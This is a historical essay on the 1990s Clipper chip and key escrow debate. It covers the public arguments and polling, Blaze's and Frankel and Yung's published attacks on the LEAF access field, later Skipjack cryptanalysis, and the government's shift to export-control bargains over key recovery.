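Only 21 commenters outside government told NIST that criminals would avoid the chip, but whether they would became central to the public argument in 1994. Denning began her case for Clipper with the value of wiretaps. She described a Chicago investigation in which the FBI stopped a street gang, acting for the Libyan government, from shooting down an airliner. She wrote that American police installed only 846 wiretaps in 1992 and aimed them at major criminals. If encryption without escrow became universal, she argued, police would lose this tool.

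Critics replied that a terrorist would be unlikely to choose a telephone whose encryption key the government held. Denning answered that criminals are often careless. The men who bombed the World Trade Center in 1993, for example, had gone back to the rental company about the truck they had used. The Justice Department had ordered $8 million worth of Clipper devices, hoping they would become so common and convenient that everyone, including criminals, would use them.

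Rivest thought the benefit would be tiny because wiretaps were few and criminals could easily use another product or encrypt their messages before Clipper did. Nobody had the data to calculate a figure, but he guessed that police could expect "at most ten" successful Clipper wiretaps a year. He also argued that helping the police was not enough to justify a measure. Few Americans, for example, would accept a bracelet that reported every citizen's location to officials with a warrant, even though it would help the police.

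Whether criminals would use Clipper depended on how common it became. If nearly every telephone had the chip, careless criminals would use it without thinking, as Denning expected. If it remained a specialty product, buyers would know what it was, and Rivest's guess might have been too high. The scheme could therefore help the police much only if nearly everyone used it, which was also the outcome that civil liberties groups feared most.

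Denning and Rotenberg also disagreed about whether encryption was already a problem. Denning wrote that it was "a fact" that new technologies, including encryption, had hampered investigations. She explained in *Encryption and Law Enforcement* (Denning, 1994) that her information came from public documents, statements by law enforcement officials and private conversations. Rotenberg knew of one reported case, which involved an encrypted file on a seized hard disk. Clipper would have made no difference in that case because it encrypted communications, not stored files.

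### Why the government adopted the standard anyway

The Commerce Department approved the standard on 4 February 1994, and it took effect on 11 March. Almost all outside comments opposed it, but the government could go ahead because the consultation was narrow. Clinton had already decided in April 1993 to promote key escrow, and NIST was consulting only on a technical standard that federal departments could choose to use when they bought equipment.

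This let NIST set aside most of the objections. When commenters feared harm to the public, NIST replied that the public did not have to use the standard. When they asked who would hold the keys, NIST replied that the attorney general would decide. Both answers were correct, but NIST's replies hardly addressed what would happen if government purchases made Clipper the usual choice in the private market too, as the administration hoped.

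Commenters complained most often about not knowing who the escrow agents would be or how they would release keys. The attorney general published both details on 4 February, the day of the approval, so the public had no chance to comment on them before the government adopted the standard. NIST maintained that the law did not require it to offer that chance.

NIST did change some technical details. One individual asked for the standard to require two key components, and NIST added the requirement. Another wanted it to provide access to both sides of a conversation, so NIST required both directions to use the same session key. Each of these changes came from a single comment and fitted the plan. Publishing the cipher would have defeated the plan, so 193 individuals and 15 industry organizations could not get it published.

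American agencies generally have to invite comments on a proposed rule and consider them, but they do not have to follow the majority. Opponents had few other ways to stop the standard. It imposed no duty on anyone outside government, so they would have had difficulty showing a court that it had injured them. Congress had never voted on Clipper, and the Justice Department could buy the first devices with forfeited assets without asking for new money. NIST answered a complaint about this by noting that Congress could still review the forfeiture fund.

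Denning thought the decision had been considered more carefully than the comment file suggests. It followed a review led by the National Security Council, and she said the review had drawn on "considerable input" from industry, CPSR and the EFF as well as from the police and intelligence agencies. Rotenberg replied that CPSR had taken no part in the review. Denning also argued that some of the national security reasons had to stay secret, so the public should be cautious about thinking it understood the full consequences. Rivest accepted secrecy about a current investigation but thought it was a poor basis for a communications policy that would last for decades.

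The administration did not reconsider its decision afterwards. Congress had authorized $800,000 for the National Research Council to study encryption policy over two years, but NIST told the Senate in June that it would not wait for the result. NIST also said the standard should remain in effect "regardless of its level of adoption within the private sector."

### The petition and the poll

CPSR turned the experts' January letter into the *Electronic Petition to Oppose Clipper*, which people signed by sending an e-mail containing the words "I oppose Clipper." The petition had more than 25,000 signatures by late February 1994 and 45,000 when *Time* reported on it in early March. CPSR delivered it to the White House on 29 April with more than 47,000 signatures, and EPIC later put the final number of responses at over 50,000.

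CPSR's *"Clipper" Petition Delivered to White House* (1994) described the petition as the largest electronic petition up to that time. Signatures came from more than 1,300 companies, including AT&T, and from more than 850 colleges and universities. Nearly a thousand signatures came from government and military sites. These affiliations are based on where the signers had e-mail accounts, so they do not mean that AT&T or the Navy opposed the chip.

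The petition is good evidence that tens of thousands of people disliked Clipper enough to send a short message, but it is a poor measure of public opinion as a whole, because the signers chose themselves and all had e-mail, which most Americans did not. Lauren Weinstein, who moderated the PRIVACY Forum and disliked Clipper, thought a well-worded e-mail petition could collect tens of thousands of names on almost any subject. Weinstein had also heard from people who were afraid to defend Clipper online, and suspected that a majority of Americans, worried about crime, might vote to ban encryption without escrow.

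A poll for *Time* and CNN soon gave some evidence against that suspicion. Yankelovich Partners questioned 1,000 Americans around the end of February 1994. Two-thirds said protecting the privacy of telephone calls was more important than preserving the ability of police to conduct wiretaps. After hearing about the Clipper chip from the interviewers, 80 percent opposed it.

If the sample was random, the sampling error on the 80 percent figure is only about 2.5 percentage points. The wording creates much more doubt. Most respondents had probably never heard of Clipper, so their answers depended on how the interviewers described it, and *Time* did not print the description. People would presumably respond differently to "a chip that lets the government listen to your calls" than to "a chip that protects your calls from everyone except police with a warrant." CPSR dropped this qualification when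 it announced that 80 percent of the American public opposed Clipper.

Most Americans also disapproved of wiretapping in general. In the 1994 General Social Survey, a national survey, 76 percent said they disapproved of it, "everything considered" (Sourcebook of Criminal Justice Statistics, *Attitudes toward wiretapping*, 1996). The figure had been between 69 and 80 percent in every listed survey since 1974. Much of the opposition to Clipper may therefore have been opposition to wiretaps, which Congress had allowed throughout those years. Not all of it was, because at least 13 percent of the people in the *Time* poll opposed Clipper without having put telephone privacy ahead of wiretaps.

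The comments, the petition and the poll each have serious weaknesses as measures of opinion, but the weaknesses differ and all three indicate opposition. Denning was right when she wrote on 9 February that nobody had yet conducted a systematic poll, but the one that followed a few weeks later did not support her case.

### PGP as protest and substitute

People who disliked Clipper could also use Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting e-mail and files that the programmer Philip Zimmermann had released in 1991. PGP encrypts each message with a new session key and then encrypts the session key with the recipient's public key. Only the recipient has the matching private key, so no third party holds a copy that officials could request.

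PGP was a political project from the start. Jarvis and Martin, in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, a later history based partly on interviews, write that Zimmermann sped up its development because of possible legislation against encryption. Senator Joe Biden had added language to a bill expressing the view that the government should be able to obtain the readable text of messages. Zimmermann later told the Senate that a democracy can usually remove bad leaders, but the wrong technology might let such leaders watch all their opponents.

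Using and sharing PGP became a way to resist government control of encryption, particularly among the Cypherpunks, a loose group of programmers and activists who wanted strong encryption to spread beyond the government's reach. The New York Times' *Battle of the Clipper Chip* (1994) described fifty of them plotting against the chip at a meeting in Mountain View, California. Other activists planned to boycott companies that used the chip. It is hard to know how many people adopted PGP because of Clipper, since the program was free and people copied it from one another, so there are no sales figures.

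The US Customs Service opened a formal investigation into the export of PGP in 1993, about two months before the White House announced Clipper. Export controls covered PGP, like other encryption, but copies had quickly spread around the world. Jarvis and Martin suggest that somebody in government may have encouraged the investigation to clear the way for key escrow, though they acknowledge they do not know who was behind it. Prosecutors dropped the case in 1996 without giving a reason.

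PGP was not yet a direct substitute for the Clipper chip because it did not encrypt telephone calls, though Zimmermann was working on a version that would. The administration's best hope was that Clipper would become standard first. Elmer-DeWitt explained that someone who bought a different system might then have "an untappable phone but no one to call." This strategy could work for telephones, which people had to buy and which worked only with compatible devices. It was much less likely to work for software, because people who wanted to exchange private messages could all get PGP for free.

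Some members of Congress could see that strong encryption was easy to get. In February 1994 Senator Patty Murray downloaded an Austrian program that used DES with a laptop and modem in her Senate office. After a hearing that May, she asked NIST how export controls could keep such software from criminals and terrorists when at least 20 million people were on the internet. NIST referred the question to the NSA.

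## The technical flaws of the chip and its protocol

The outside reviewers of 1993 published their conclusions about Skipjack but not about the LEAF, the field that officials needed for access. Matt Blaze, then starting his career at Bell Laboratories, tested the LEAF and wrote up his results in April 1994. He recalled in 2011 that most objections to Clipper had been either political or impossible to settle without classified information. He instead used the hardware to investigate what prevented someone from using Skipjack without sending a working LEAF.

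The NSA gave Blaze the hardware. Some of its staff had visited Bell Labs to answer questions, and Blaze and his colleague Steve Bellovin asked, half-jokingly, whether they could post a summary online. The NSA agreed, and a week after the summary appeared, it invited Blaze to its headquarters, where he got samples of a new encryption card and permission to publish his results.

The card, code-named Tessera and later Fortezza, plugged into a laptop and was intended for e-mail and files. It contained the Capstone chip, which had all of Clipper's functions. Blaze connected a prototype to a Sun workstation and wrote software that sent data to the chip and read the results. To test Clipper itself, he would have had to remove it from a telephone device and work out what each pin did.

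### Guessing a valid LEAF

To evade escrow, a user needs a LEAF that the receiving chip will accept but that contains no usable copy of the session key. *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994) found that the designers had blocked the obvious ways to make one, such as reusing or altering an old LEAF. The user also could not move the checksum from a valid LEAF to an invalid one, because the chip encrypted the whole field as a unit under the family key.

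But the receiving chip had no way to check the identifier or the encrypted session key. It could check only the 16-bit checksum, and a cheat could guess that. There are 2^128 possible LEAFs. For any given session key and initialization vector, about 2^112 of them have a valid checksum:

2^112 / 2^128 = 1 / 2^16 = 1 / 65,536

A random 128-bit string has a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing, so a cheat needs 65,536 tries on average. The cheat can make these tries in private because the sending card runs the same check as the receiving card.

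Each try took Blaze's equipment about 38 milliseconds, so a search would take an average of 65,536 × 0.038 = 2,490 seconds, or about 42 minutes. At that speed, the chance of success within an hour is about 76 percent. Sixty cards working together would need less than 45 seconds on average.

Some accounts give 28 minutes, the figure in Blaze's draft of May 1994, instead of 42. Bellovin (1994), in *Matt Blaze's Clipper attack*, traces the 28 minutes to 2^15, or 32,768, tries at 50 milliseconds each. Random strings pass or fail independently, so the average is the full 65,536 tries. Halving that number would be correct if exactly one of 65,536 candidates were valid and the cheat tried them in order. In *Final version of Clipper Protocol Failure paper* (1994), Blaze asked people to cite the August version, which has the 42-minute figure.

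Finding the weakness did not require a card. In an online post on 27 January 1994, eight days before the government approved the standard, Ken Shirriff suggested that guessing might defeat the checksum. Blaze credits him with apparently being the first to suggest this.

### Telephone calls and stored messages

A 42-minute delay makes the search impractical for a telephone call. The caller cannot do the search in advance either, because the two devices negotiate a new session key for each call and neither can predict it. According to Denning and Smid, AT&T's device added further protection by giving the user no way to test LEAFs and by timing out if a valid one did not arrive quickly.

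A more basic obstacle to cheating is that both devices send a LEAF for the same session key, so if only one caller cheats, the police can still get the key from the other caller's LEAF. Yair Frankel of Sandia National Laboratories and Moti Yung of IBM pointed this out in 1995.

The delay matters much less for files and e-mail. Blaze wrote a simple program for storing encrypted files, then a version that forged the LEAF. The forgery added 30 to 50 minutes but ran in the background, so the user could normally keep working. Forging a LEAF would also delay an e-mail, but someone who wrote to only a few people might be able to prepare session keys and forged LEAFs beforehand. The recipient could use unmodified equipment and would not have to cooperate.

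If officials later intercepted such a message and used the family key, they would find a correct checksum, a random identifier and a random string in place of the encrypted session key. The identifier would probably not match any existing chip, since it has more than four billion possible values.

Two people who both wanted to cheat could do so without guessing. The receiver could have the card generate a LEAF and load it back into the card, so the sender never had to transmit one. This gave the receiver the wrong initialization vector, but in one common mode of encryption that error garbles only the first block, so the sender could put a dummy block at the front. Blaze considered this method less dangerous to the government's plan than guessing because it worked only between modified systems, and people who could arrange that could also agree to use another cipher.

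### What failed and what did not

Blaze's attacks let people use Skipjack at full strength while denying the government access. They did not help anyone read somebody else's messages. Blaze noted that removing a working LEAF made the users' communications slightly safer, since it eliminated one possible means of access.

Saying that Blaze "broke" the Clipper chip is misleading, because he did not break Skipjack, recover a key or listen to a call. Crypto Museum correctly describes the attack as disabling escrow, but it discusses AT&T's telephone device and then the flaw without mentioning that Blaze tested a different product. The front-page headline in the *New York Times*, "Flaw Found in Federal Plan for Wiretapping," was more accurate. The story, which circulated online as *NYT article* (1994), quoted Denning as saying, "I don't think this undermines the Clipper."

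In its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*, released on 2 June 1994, NIST stressed that users' privacy was intact and concluded that the technology had "clearly" met its basic design objective. That objective was to provide both strong encryption and lawful access. Blaze had attacked only the lawful access, so NIST's assurance about privacy did not address his criticism.

### The government's reply and the possible repairs

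NIST followed the statement with a technical fact sheet, which Ferguson (1994) reposted in *NIST responds to LEAF-blower*. It stated that the NSA's designers had fully understood such attacks when they designed the chip and had chosen a 16-bit checksum because of other constraints. Industry had at first opposed any checksum, because a transmission error in the LEAF would stop a call from working, but later accepted one if the whole field stayed within 128 bits. The encrypted session key needed 80 of those bits and the identifier took 32, which left 16 for the checksum. The designers had first planned a 25-bit identifier, but extended it so that several manufacturers could number their own chips.

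If the identifier had stayed at 25 bits and the other seven had gone to the checksum, the average search on Blaze's equipment would have taken more than three and a half days. This would have left fewer serial numbers, and whether the trade-off would have been worthwhile is a matter of judgment.

The NSA's defense is convincing for telephones, the first intended application, but weaker for a card meant for e-mail, where a user could wait an hour. NIST indirectly acknowledged the difference by announcing that production cards would have additional safeguards. NIST also argued that people trying to avoid a wiretap would find it easier to buy a device without escrow or encrypt twice. This was probably true, but an awkward defense for a system meant to preserve wiretapping.

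Blaze considered several repairs. The search times here apply his 38 milliseconds per try to a cheat with one card:

| Repair | Effect on the search | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Slow each check to two seconds | The average rises to about 36 hours | Honest users wait noticeably longer to connect |
| Delay or disable a card after too many bad LEAFs | The cheat probably runs out of tries | An enemy who injects noise can disable an honest user's card |
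| Extend the LEAF to 192 bits and use the extra 64 for the checksum | Guessing becomes infeasible | Chips, protocols and products need redesign |
| Keep 128 bits, but drop 16 bits of the encrypted session key to make a 32-bit checksum | The average rises to about five years | Police must search for the missing bits, which takes a few seconds |
| Sell cards only to trusted users | Fewer cheats get a card | The public cannot use the system widely |

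Dropping part of the encrypted session key looks like the best tradeoff, since it makes cheating 65,536 times harder and delays the police by a few seconds. According to Denning and Smid, however, the production cards would use measures such as a counter that paused or locked the card after too many faulty LEAFs. A counter fits more easily into an existing design, but it gives attackers a new way to disable honest users' equipment. For example, someone could lock an ambulance service's equipment by sending it a stream of bad LEAFs.

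None of the changes to the checksum would stop two cooperating cheats. The chip could refuse LEAFs it had generated, but then honest users would have trouble decrypting their own stored files, and cheats could get around the rule by using two chips.

### Attributing a message to the wrong user

*Escrow Encryption Systems Visited* (Frankel and Yung, 1995) showed that a LEAF did not prove which chip had encrypted a message. Criminals could attach an honest person's LEAF to their own messages, which Frankel and Yung called "squeezing" the LEAF.

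They demonstrated this on two MYK-78T chips, the version in AT&T's telephone device, using a circuit board built at GTE Laboratories. The chips used a mode in which the cipher generates a stream of bits from the session key and the initialization vector. The sender XORs the stream with the message, and the receiver XORs it again to get the message back. The attack had four steps:

1. The honest user's chip, A, and the attacker's chip, B, receive the same session key. Chip A sends an initialization vector, a LEAF and an encrypted message.
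2. The attacker loads A's vector and LEAF into B and sets B to decrypt. When encrypting, B would choose its own vector, which would not match A's LEAF.
3. The attacker gives B a string of zeros to decrypt. XOR with zero changes nothing, so B outputs the bare stream.
4. The attacker XORs the stream with a new message and sends the result with A's LEAF.

Chip B then accepted and decrypted this transmission. Police who intercepted it would see A's identifier and ask the escrow agents for A's unit key. With that key they could read the attacker's message, since the session key was the same, but they could also decrypt any encrypted call that A's innocent owner had made or would make.

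Officials could attribute intercepted traffic to the wrong user, but only if an attacker met two conditions. The attacker first needed a session with the victim, to learn a session key and get a matching LEAF. Frankel and Yung imagined a criminal group running a pay-per-call telephone service to collect LEAFs from its customers. The attacker also had to be able to handle the key and the LEAF outside the sealed hardware.

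Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which AT&T's device used, makes the attack harder because an honest person at the other end helps determine the next session key. The attacker therefore needs an accomplice who will reuse the old key. Frankel and Yung showed by experiment that the chips allowed the substitution, but they did not carry it out between two finished telephone devices.

Police can often recognize a suspect's voice on a telephone call, so a false identifier might not mislead them for long, but they have no voice to recognize when the chip is used to send data. Frankel and Yung also warned that criminals could use the weakness to create an alibi by making their own chip appear to be in use somewhere else. They thought courts should know that an identifier could not prove who had sent a message.

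They also improved on Blaze's attack for two users who cooperate to cheat. The pair compute a second key from the real session key, make genuine LEAFs for the second key and send those, because a wiretapper would notice if the LEAF were missing. Police who follow every procedure correctly will obtain a unit key and recover the second key, which decrypts the call into gibberish. The attack works during a live call, requires no guessing and would succeed however long the checksum was. Counting bad LEAFs would not stop it either, because every LEAF is valid.

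As a partial remedy, Frankel and Yung suggested making the session key depend on the identities of both devices and having the chips verify this internally. A stolen LEAF would then be useless in another conversation. To stop users from cheating together, the chips would also have to authenticate the messages and the devices that sent and received them, which would require much more computation.

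### Shared secrets and sealed hardware

All Clipper chips shared one family key, so anyone who obtained it could have identified the chips on any intercepted call and learned who was communicating with whom. Someone who also knew Skipjack and how LEAFs were made could have computed a valid checksum without Blaze's 42-minute search. The chips accepted their keys only once, so the government could not have replaced the family key in existing chips after a leak.

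The escrow databases were a separate risk because together they could unlock every chip. In his 2011 retrospective, Blaze called the growing key database "a very attractive target." A thief would have needed material from both agents, but Denning and Smid report that each agent kept four complete sets, divided between two safes, in case one was destroyed. The planned automated system would have moved the components to workstations and sent them to the police electronically, which would have been faster than carrying floppy disks but would also have given attackers a network to break into.

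The secrecy of both the family key and Skipjack depended on the chip's tamper resistance. NIST had estimated that the chip could resist a well-funded laboratory for one to four years. Crypto Museum displays a detailed photograph of the chip's interior, which Travis Goodspeed published in April 2009, as evidence that chips are easy to open and reverse-engineer. The photograph shows that the package could be opened without destroying the circuit, but not that anybody extracted the keys.

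Secrecy also limited who could look for faults. The NSA briefed Brickell and the four other reviewers on the LEAF in June 1993, but Blaze had no access to classified information and found the problem through the card's ordinary interface. Two of the reviewers, Stephen Kent and David Maher, later commented on his paper.

### Public analysis of Skipjack after 1998

The NSA published Skipjack on 24 June 1998. Eli Biham, Adi Shamir and three colleagues in Israel issued their first observations the next day, according to their list of papers, *Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm* (1998). A week later, Biham, Biryukov and colleagues (1998), in *Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-3XOR in 2^20 time using 2^9 chosen plaintexts*, broke a version with three of the cipher's 320 XOR operations removed. An attacker who could get about 500 messages of their choice encrypted could find the key in about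 a million steps, or a few seconds on a personal computer. The real Skipjack did not have this weakness, but it was surprising that such a small change could make the cipher so easy to break.

The best-known result on the original Skipjack design concerns 31 of its 32 rounds. In *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials*, Biham, Biryukov and Shamir (2005) found that if two inputs differ in a certain way, the results 24 rounds later cannot differ in a certain other way, whatever the key. A trial key that implies this impossible difference must be wrong. By examining many pairs of messages, they could discard about seven-eighths of all possible keys and then test the rest one by one.

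The attack takes about 2^78 steps, compared with 2^80 for trying every key, so it is only four times faster. It also requires at least 2^34 (about 17 billion) messages chosen by the attacker. It works on 31 rounds but not on the full 32, where discarding the wrong keys would take longer than trying them all. A margin of one round is small by the standards of public cipher design. The NSA may have known exactly how many rounds the cipher needed, but no one can tell from the published research.

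Some claims against Skipjack turned out to be wrong. Granboulan (2001) found errors in several attacks on shortened versions that other researchers had published in 1999. In *Cryptanalysis of full Skipjack block cipher*, Phan (2002) announced an attack on all 32 rounds that needed only 2^44 encryptions, which would have made the cipher insecure. But in a later review, *Advanced differential-style cryptanalysis of the NSA's skipjack block cipher*, Kim and Phan (2009) acknowledged that an attack on the full cipher was still elusive. Their best results assume that the attacker can see encryption under several keys with a known mathematical relationship. A telephone that negotiates a new key for each call would not normally provide this.

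Eleven years of public analysis supported the 1993 reviewers' conclusions. In a NIST presentation, Roginsky explained that 80 bits of security had become insufficient, and NIST restricted encryption with Skipjack after 2010. The restriction is consistent with the reviewers' estimate that the key would last 30 to 40 years, because NIST wanted to retire the cipher well before anybody could break it.

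NIST withdrew the escrow standard on 19 October 2015 (*Announcing the Withdrawal of Six (6) Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS)*, 2015). One commenter had supported the withdrawal, citing vulnerabilities in escrowed encryption and the possible misuse of escrowed keys. In *New NIST Encryption Guidelines* (2016), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier saw "nothing sinister" in the decision to drop Skipjack, because he considered its key and 64-bit blocks too small for modern computers.

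### Whether better engineering would have saved Clipper

Blaze thought in 2011 that his paper might have hastened the end of key escrow, but that a sounder mechanism would probably not have saved it. No checksum could remove the danger of a large key database. Clipper also required special hardware just as it was becoming possible to encrypt in software at almost no extra cost.

He added that the police had managed without escrow. The latest federal wiretap report listed 3,194 wiretaps. Investigators had encountered encryption in six of them, and it had not kept them from the evidence in any of the six. He explained that they could often get the readable text or the keys from a suspect's computer instead. These figures leave out any wiretaps that investigators never requested because they expected to hear only encrypted speech. The FBI had made a similar point about digital telephony in the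 early 1990s.

### Design lessons

The 16-bit checksum was adequate for a telephone but not for an e-mail card containing the same kind of chip. Designers should therefore set such limits to suit the most exposed product that will use the chip, and assume that attackers can test guesses on their own equipment.

The two-person attacks and the theft of an honest user's LEAF worked because the chip never verified that the LEAF belonged to the message it came with, so a longer checksum would not have stopped them. An access field needs a cryptographic link to both the message and the devices. Without one, investigators should treat the identifier as a lead, not proof.

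Blaze attributed much of the difficulty to the fact that the wiretapper took no part in the conversation. An ordinary security protocol protects the people using it, so they have a reason to run it correctly. Clipper served an outsider, who had to rely on a chip in the user's possession and could do little else once it had been sold. The same problem arises with an AI chip that is supposed to restrict its owner.

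The family key and the permanent unit keys show why a design should limit what one stolen secret can unlock and allow that secret to be replaced. Frankel and Yung proposed that sealed equipment at the escrow agents decrypt the intercepted messages, so that the police would receive the text but never the unit key. This would have prevented officers from keeping a key after a warrant expired, but the agents would still have had to protect their stored keys.

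The Skipjack cipher remained unbroken after publication, but an outsider found the LEAF's weakness within months of getting a card. The government had kept both designs secret and had sought a published outside opinion only on the cipher. It would have learned more by inviting attacks on the access mechanism before adopting the standard, because that was the new and untested part of the design.

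## The abandonment of key escrow, 1994–2000

Seven weeks after NIST defended the Clipper chip against Blaze's paper, the White House began to back away from the chip, though not from key escrow. It spent most of the next five years trying to get the same access through software, and it used export permission to reward companies that cooperated.

### Gore's letter of July 1994

On 20 July 1994 Vice President Al Gore wrote to Representative Maria Cantwell, who had proposed a bill to relax export controls on encryption. He told her that Clipper was a standard for telephone calls, not for computer or video networks (Gore 1994). For those networks, he offered to work with industry on a "more versatile, less expensive system." It would be voluntary and exportable, use an unclassified cipher, and be able to run in software. Private companies could act as escrow agents, and an agent that released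 a key without legal authority would be strictly liable. Commenters had asked NIST for much of this in 1993 without success.

EFF (1994) concluded two days later that "Clipper is a dead end." Senator Patrick Leahy saw "no change in policy" because the administration still supported both key escrow and the chip (*Statement of Patrick Leahy on Vice President Gore's Clipper Chip Letter*, 1994). According to the *Cyphernomicon*, a guide to the Cypherpunks' concerns, the law professor Michael Froomkin called the letter "a nullity" and complained that Cantwell had dropped her bill for nothing. The chip did fail, as the EFF had predicted, but the administration's policy of promoting key escrow continued, as Leahy had said.

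That September FBI Director Louis Freeh said he would ask Congress to ban encryption without escrow if wiretaps encountered it. The White House disavowed the remark, but Freeh repeated it over the following months. Companies that negotiated with the administration over voluntary escrow therefore knew that Freeh wanted to make escrow compulsory.

### Sales of Clipper devices

The National Research Council reported that AT&T had sold 10,000 to 15,000 telephone devices of all models by early 1996, while a higher estimate is about 17,000 by the fall of 1995. The FBI bought about 9,000 Clipper models to get the market started, which was more than half of AT&T's total sales by either estimate.

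Most of the devices that went to customers other than the FBI were an exportable model without escrow, bought in Venezuela and several Middle Eastern countries. On the higher estimate, these customers received 8,000 devices in total, so private customers bought fewer than 4,000 Clipper devices, and possibly far fewer. Blaze wrote in a photo caption, *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*, that even most of the government's units sat unopened in storage for over ten years.

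The exportable model outsold the Clipper model among buyers outside the government, even though Blaze had heard that its 40-bit cipher was embarrassingly weak. Customers may have been avoiding escrow, but the sales don't establish this, because buyers may not have known how weak the cipher was, and some private buyers may not have known about the escrow. AT&T left the Clipper chip out of its product literature, so customers had to ask a knowledgeable salesperson about it.

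Price and low demand are also plausible explanations. Each device cost over $1,000 and was useless unless the person at the other end had one too. AT&T had recalled the original DES model soon after the government announced Clipper, so there is no way to compare sales of the same device with and without escrow. By 1997 no other company had released a mass-market secure telephone, which suggests that few people wanted one at that price.

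The government did not need to persuade anyone to adopt key escrow inside the military. By 1995 the NSA had asked for bids on 750,000 Fortezza cards, the escrowed cards Blaze had tested, for a Defense Department messaging system.

### How export controls worked

The government's main leverage was its control over what companies could sell abroad. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) describes two systems of control. The Commerce Department licensed goods with both civilian and military uses, and it considered whether foreigners could buy the same thing elsewhere. The State Department licensed munitions, a category that included encryption on the NSA's advice, and it did not have to consider whether foreigners had other suppliers.

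A munitions license covered one product and one named customer, and getting one could take weeks or months. This was a serious obstacle for software companies, which often sold through resellers and did not know who their final customers were.

In 1992 the NSA and the Commerce Department agreed with RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software, to speed up export approval for products that used either of two RSA ciphers with keys of up to 40 bits. Exports of DES, which has a 56-bit key, remained restricted.

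A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a personal computer of 1992 could try them all in about a month. A 56-bit key takes 2^16, or 65,536, times as long. In July 1998 the EFF showed that even this was too little. It built a machine for $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours, after trying about a quarter of the possibilities. A quarter of 2^56 is 2^54, so the same machine could have tried every 40-bit key in

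56 hours / 2^14 ≈ 12 seconds

The export limits also weakened encryption inside the United States. Diffie and Landau explain that the typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. It could have sold a stronger version at home, but it would have had to develop two products that worked together, and the stronger one would have shown foreign customers that theirs was weaker. Most companies found it simpler to sell the weak version everywhere.

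Export controls became more important to the government when Clipper failed, because it could attach new conditions to export permission without asking Congress for a law. It had no such power over private buyers at home. In October 1994 lawyers at the Congressional Research Service concluded that requiring Clipper outside federal computer systems would take legislation. The government therefore offered companies a series of export concessions:

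| Date | Key length that companies could export fairly easily | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 40 bits | Use of an approved cipher |
| 1995 (proposal) | 64 bits | An approved escrow agent holds the keys |
| January 1997 | 56 bits | The company promises to develop key recovery |
| September 1998 | 56 bits | No promise of key recovery |
| January 2000 | Any length | A one-time review, with tighter rules for sales to foreign governments |

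### Escrow in software, 1995

The administration hardly consulted industry for a year, then proposed in August and September 1995 to let companies export software with 64-bit keys if the keys were "properly escrowed." NIST published ten draft criteria that November. They would have required that the software not work until an escrow agent held its keys, and that the agent be certified by the US government or by a foreign government that had a formal agreement with the United States. The software also could not exchange encrypted messages with products that did not meet the criteria, so a foreign company that bought it could not have used its encryption with a supplier who had any other kind of product.

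The 64-bit limit suggests that officials did not fully trust the escrow system. If they had, they could have allowed keys of any length, since they would have been able to get the keys from escrow. They presumably wanted to be able to break the encryption if someone bypassed the escrow or a foreign escrow agent refused to help.

By then companies and researchers had designed several alternatives to Clipper. In a system from Trusted Information Systems, the user's software encrypted each session key with the public key of a "data recovery center" and attached the result to the message or file. The center used its private key to decrypt the session key if it received a court order or a request from the owner. The system needed no secret cipher or special chip, and the center did not have to store users' keys. But the center's private key was as tempting a target as Clipper's key database.

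The cryptographer Adi Shamir proposed escrowing only part of each key. For example, an agent might hold 216 bits of a 256-bit key. Officials who obtained those bits would still have to search 2^40 possibilities to find the rest, which would be feasible for one suspect but not for a whole population.

Some businesses did want a way to recover their own data. ViaCrypt sold a business edition of PGP that let an employer decrypt files and messages its employees had encrypted. The employer held the extra key and decided when to use it, whereas the government wanted an outside agent to hold the key and release it without telling the user.

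### The key recovery bargain, 1996

On 12 July 1996 the White House announced a revised plan, now called key recovery, in which "trusted private sector parties" would hold the keys. Bruce McConnell, who had co-chaired the interagency committee on encryption, told Jarvis and Martin that the administration marketed key recovery as something everybody would want because people lose their keys. That is a good reason to keep a spare key for an encrypted file, but not for a telephone call, because two phones that lose a session key can negotiate another.

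The IEEE, an engineers' society, reported that the administration would temporarily drop some export restrictions in return for cooperation such as "investments in products that support key recovery." Gore announced the terms in October. For two years from 1 January 1997, companies could export 56-bit encryption after a one-time review if they committed to building and marketing products with key recovery. Permission lasted six months at a time, and a company that made too little progress could lose it. After that two-year period, exported encryption over 40 bits would need key recovery.

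Eleven companies, including Apple, IBM and RSA, formed a Key Recovery Alliance that month, and it grew to more than fifty members. It is doubtful how many of them intended to deliver key recovery products, because a company could get immediate permission to export DES by promising a product that it might never have to finish. Jim Bidzos, RSA's chief executive, wrote in September 1997 that key recovery was like giving the government "the keys to all of our personal and professional lives." He later recalled that some members had wanted to help, while others had just not wanted to refuse a government proposal.

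In November 1996 President Clinton moved civilian encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's controls. Companies had wanted this for years, but Diffie and Landau note that the State Department's licensing staff moved too and that the Justice Department gained a role in the process. Many people therefore expected little to change.

### The National Research Council study

The National Research Council appointed sixteen experts from government, industry and science to carry out the study of encryption policy that Congress had ordered. Thirteen of them received security clearances. Kenneth Dam, who had been a senior State Department official under President Reagan, chaired the committee, and its members included a former deputy director of the NSA and a former attorney general. The committee worked for eighteen months, questioned officials and manufacturers, and published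 its report in 1996.

The committee concluded that the advantages of widespread encryption outweighed the disadvantages, although opponents of escrow had expected such a group to support the administration. It recommended that no law bar any form of encryption within the United States, that products using DES become easy to export, and that the government gradually relax its other export controls but not abolish them. To help the police, it suggested giving them more resources to deal with new technology and asked the government to consider making it a separate offense to use encryption to commit a crime.

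The committee did not reject escrow outright. Most people had no encryption, and the committee observed that escrowed encryption would protect them better than none, though less well than the same encryption without escrow. It saw few problems with government agents holding keys for the government's own work. It advised the government to try escrow on a small scale before promoting it, because nobody had enough experience to know how often the safeguards would fail.

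The committee also criticized the government for developing Clipper out of public view and without a coherent plan for other countries. It considered the lack of an international plan a major failing because business communications are global. It also found that the public could debate encryption policy properly without classified information. Most of its members had security clearances, which made this finding a strong answer to Denning's 1994 argument that some of the reasons for Clipper had to remain secret.

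### *The Risks of Key Recovery*

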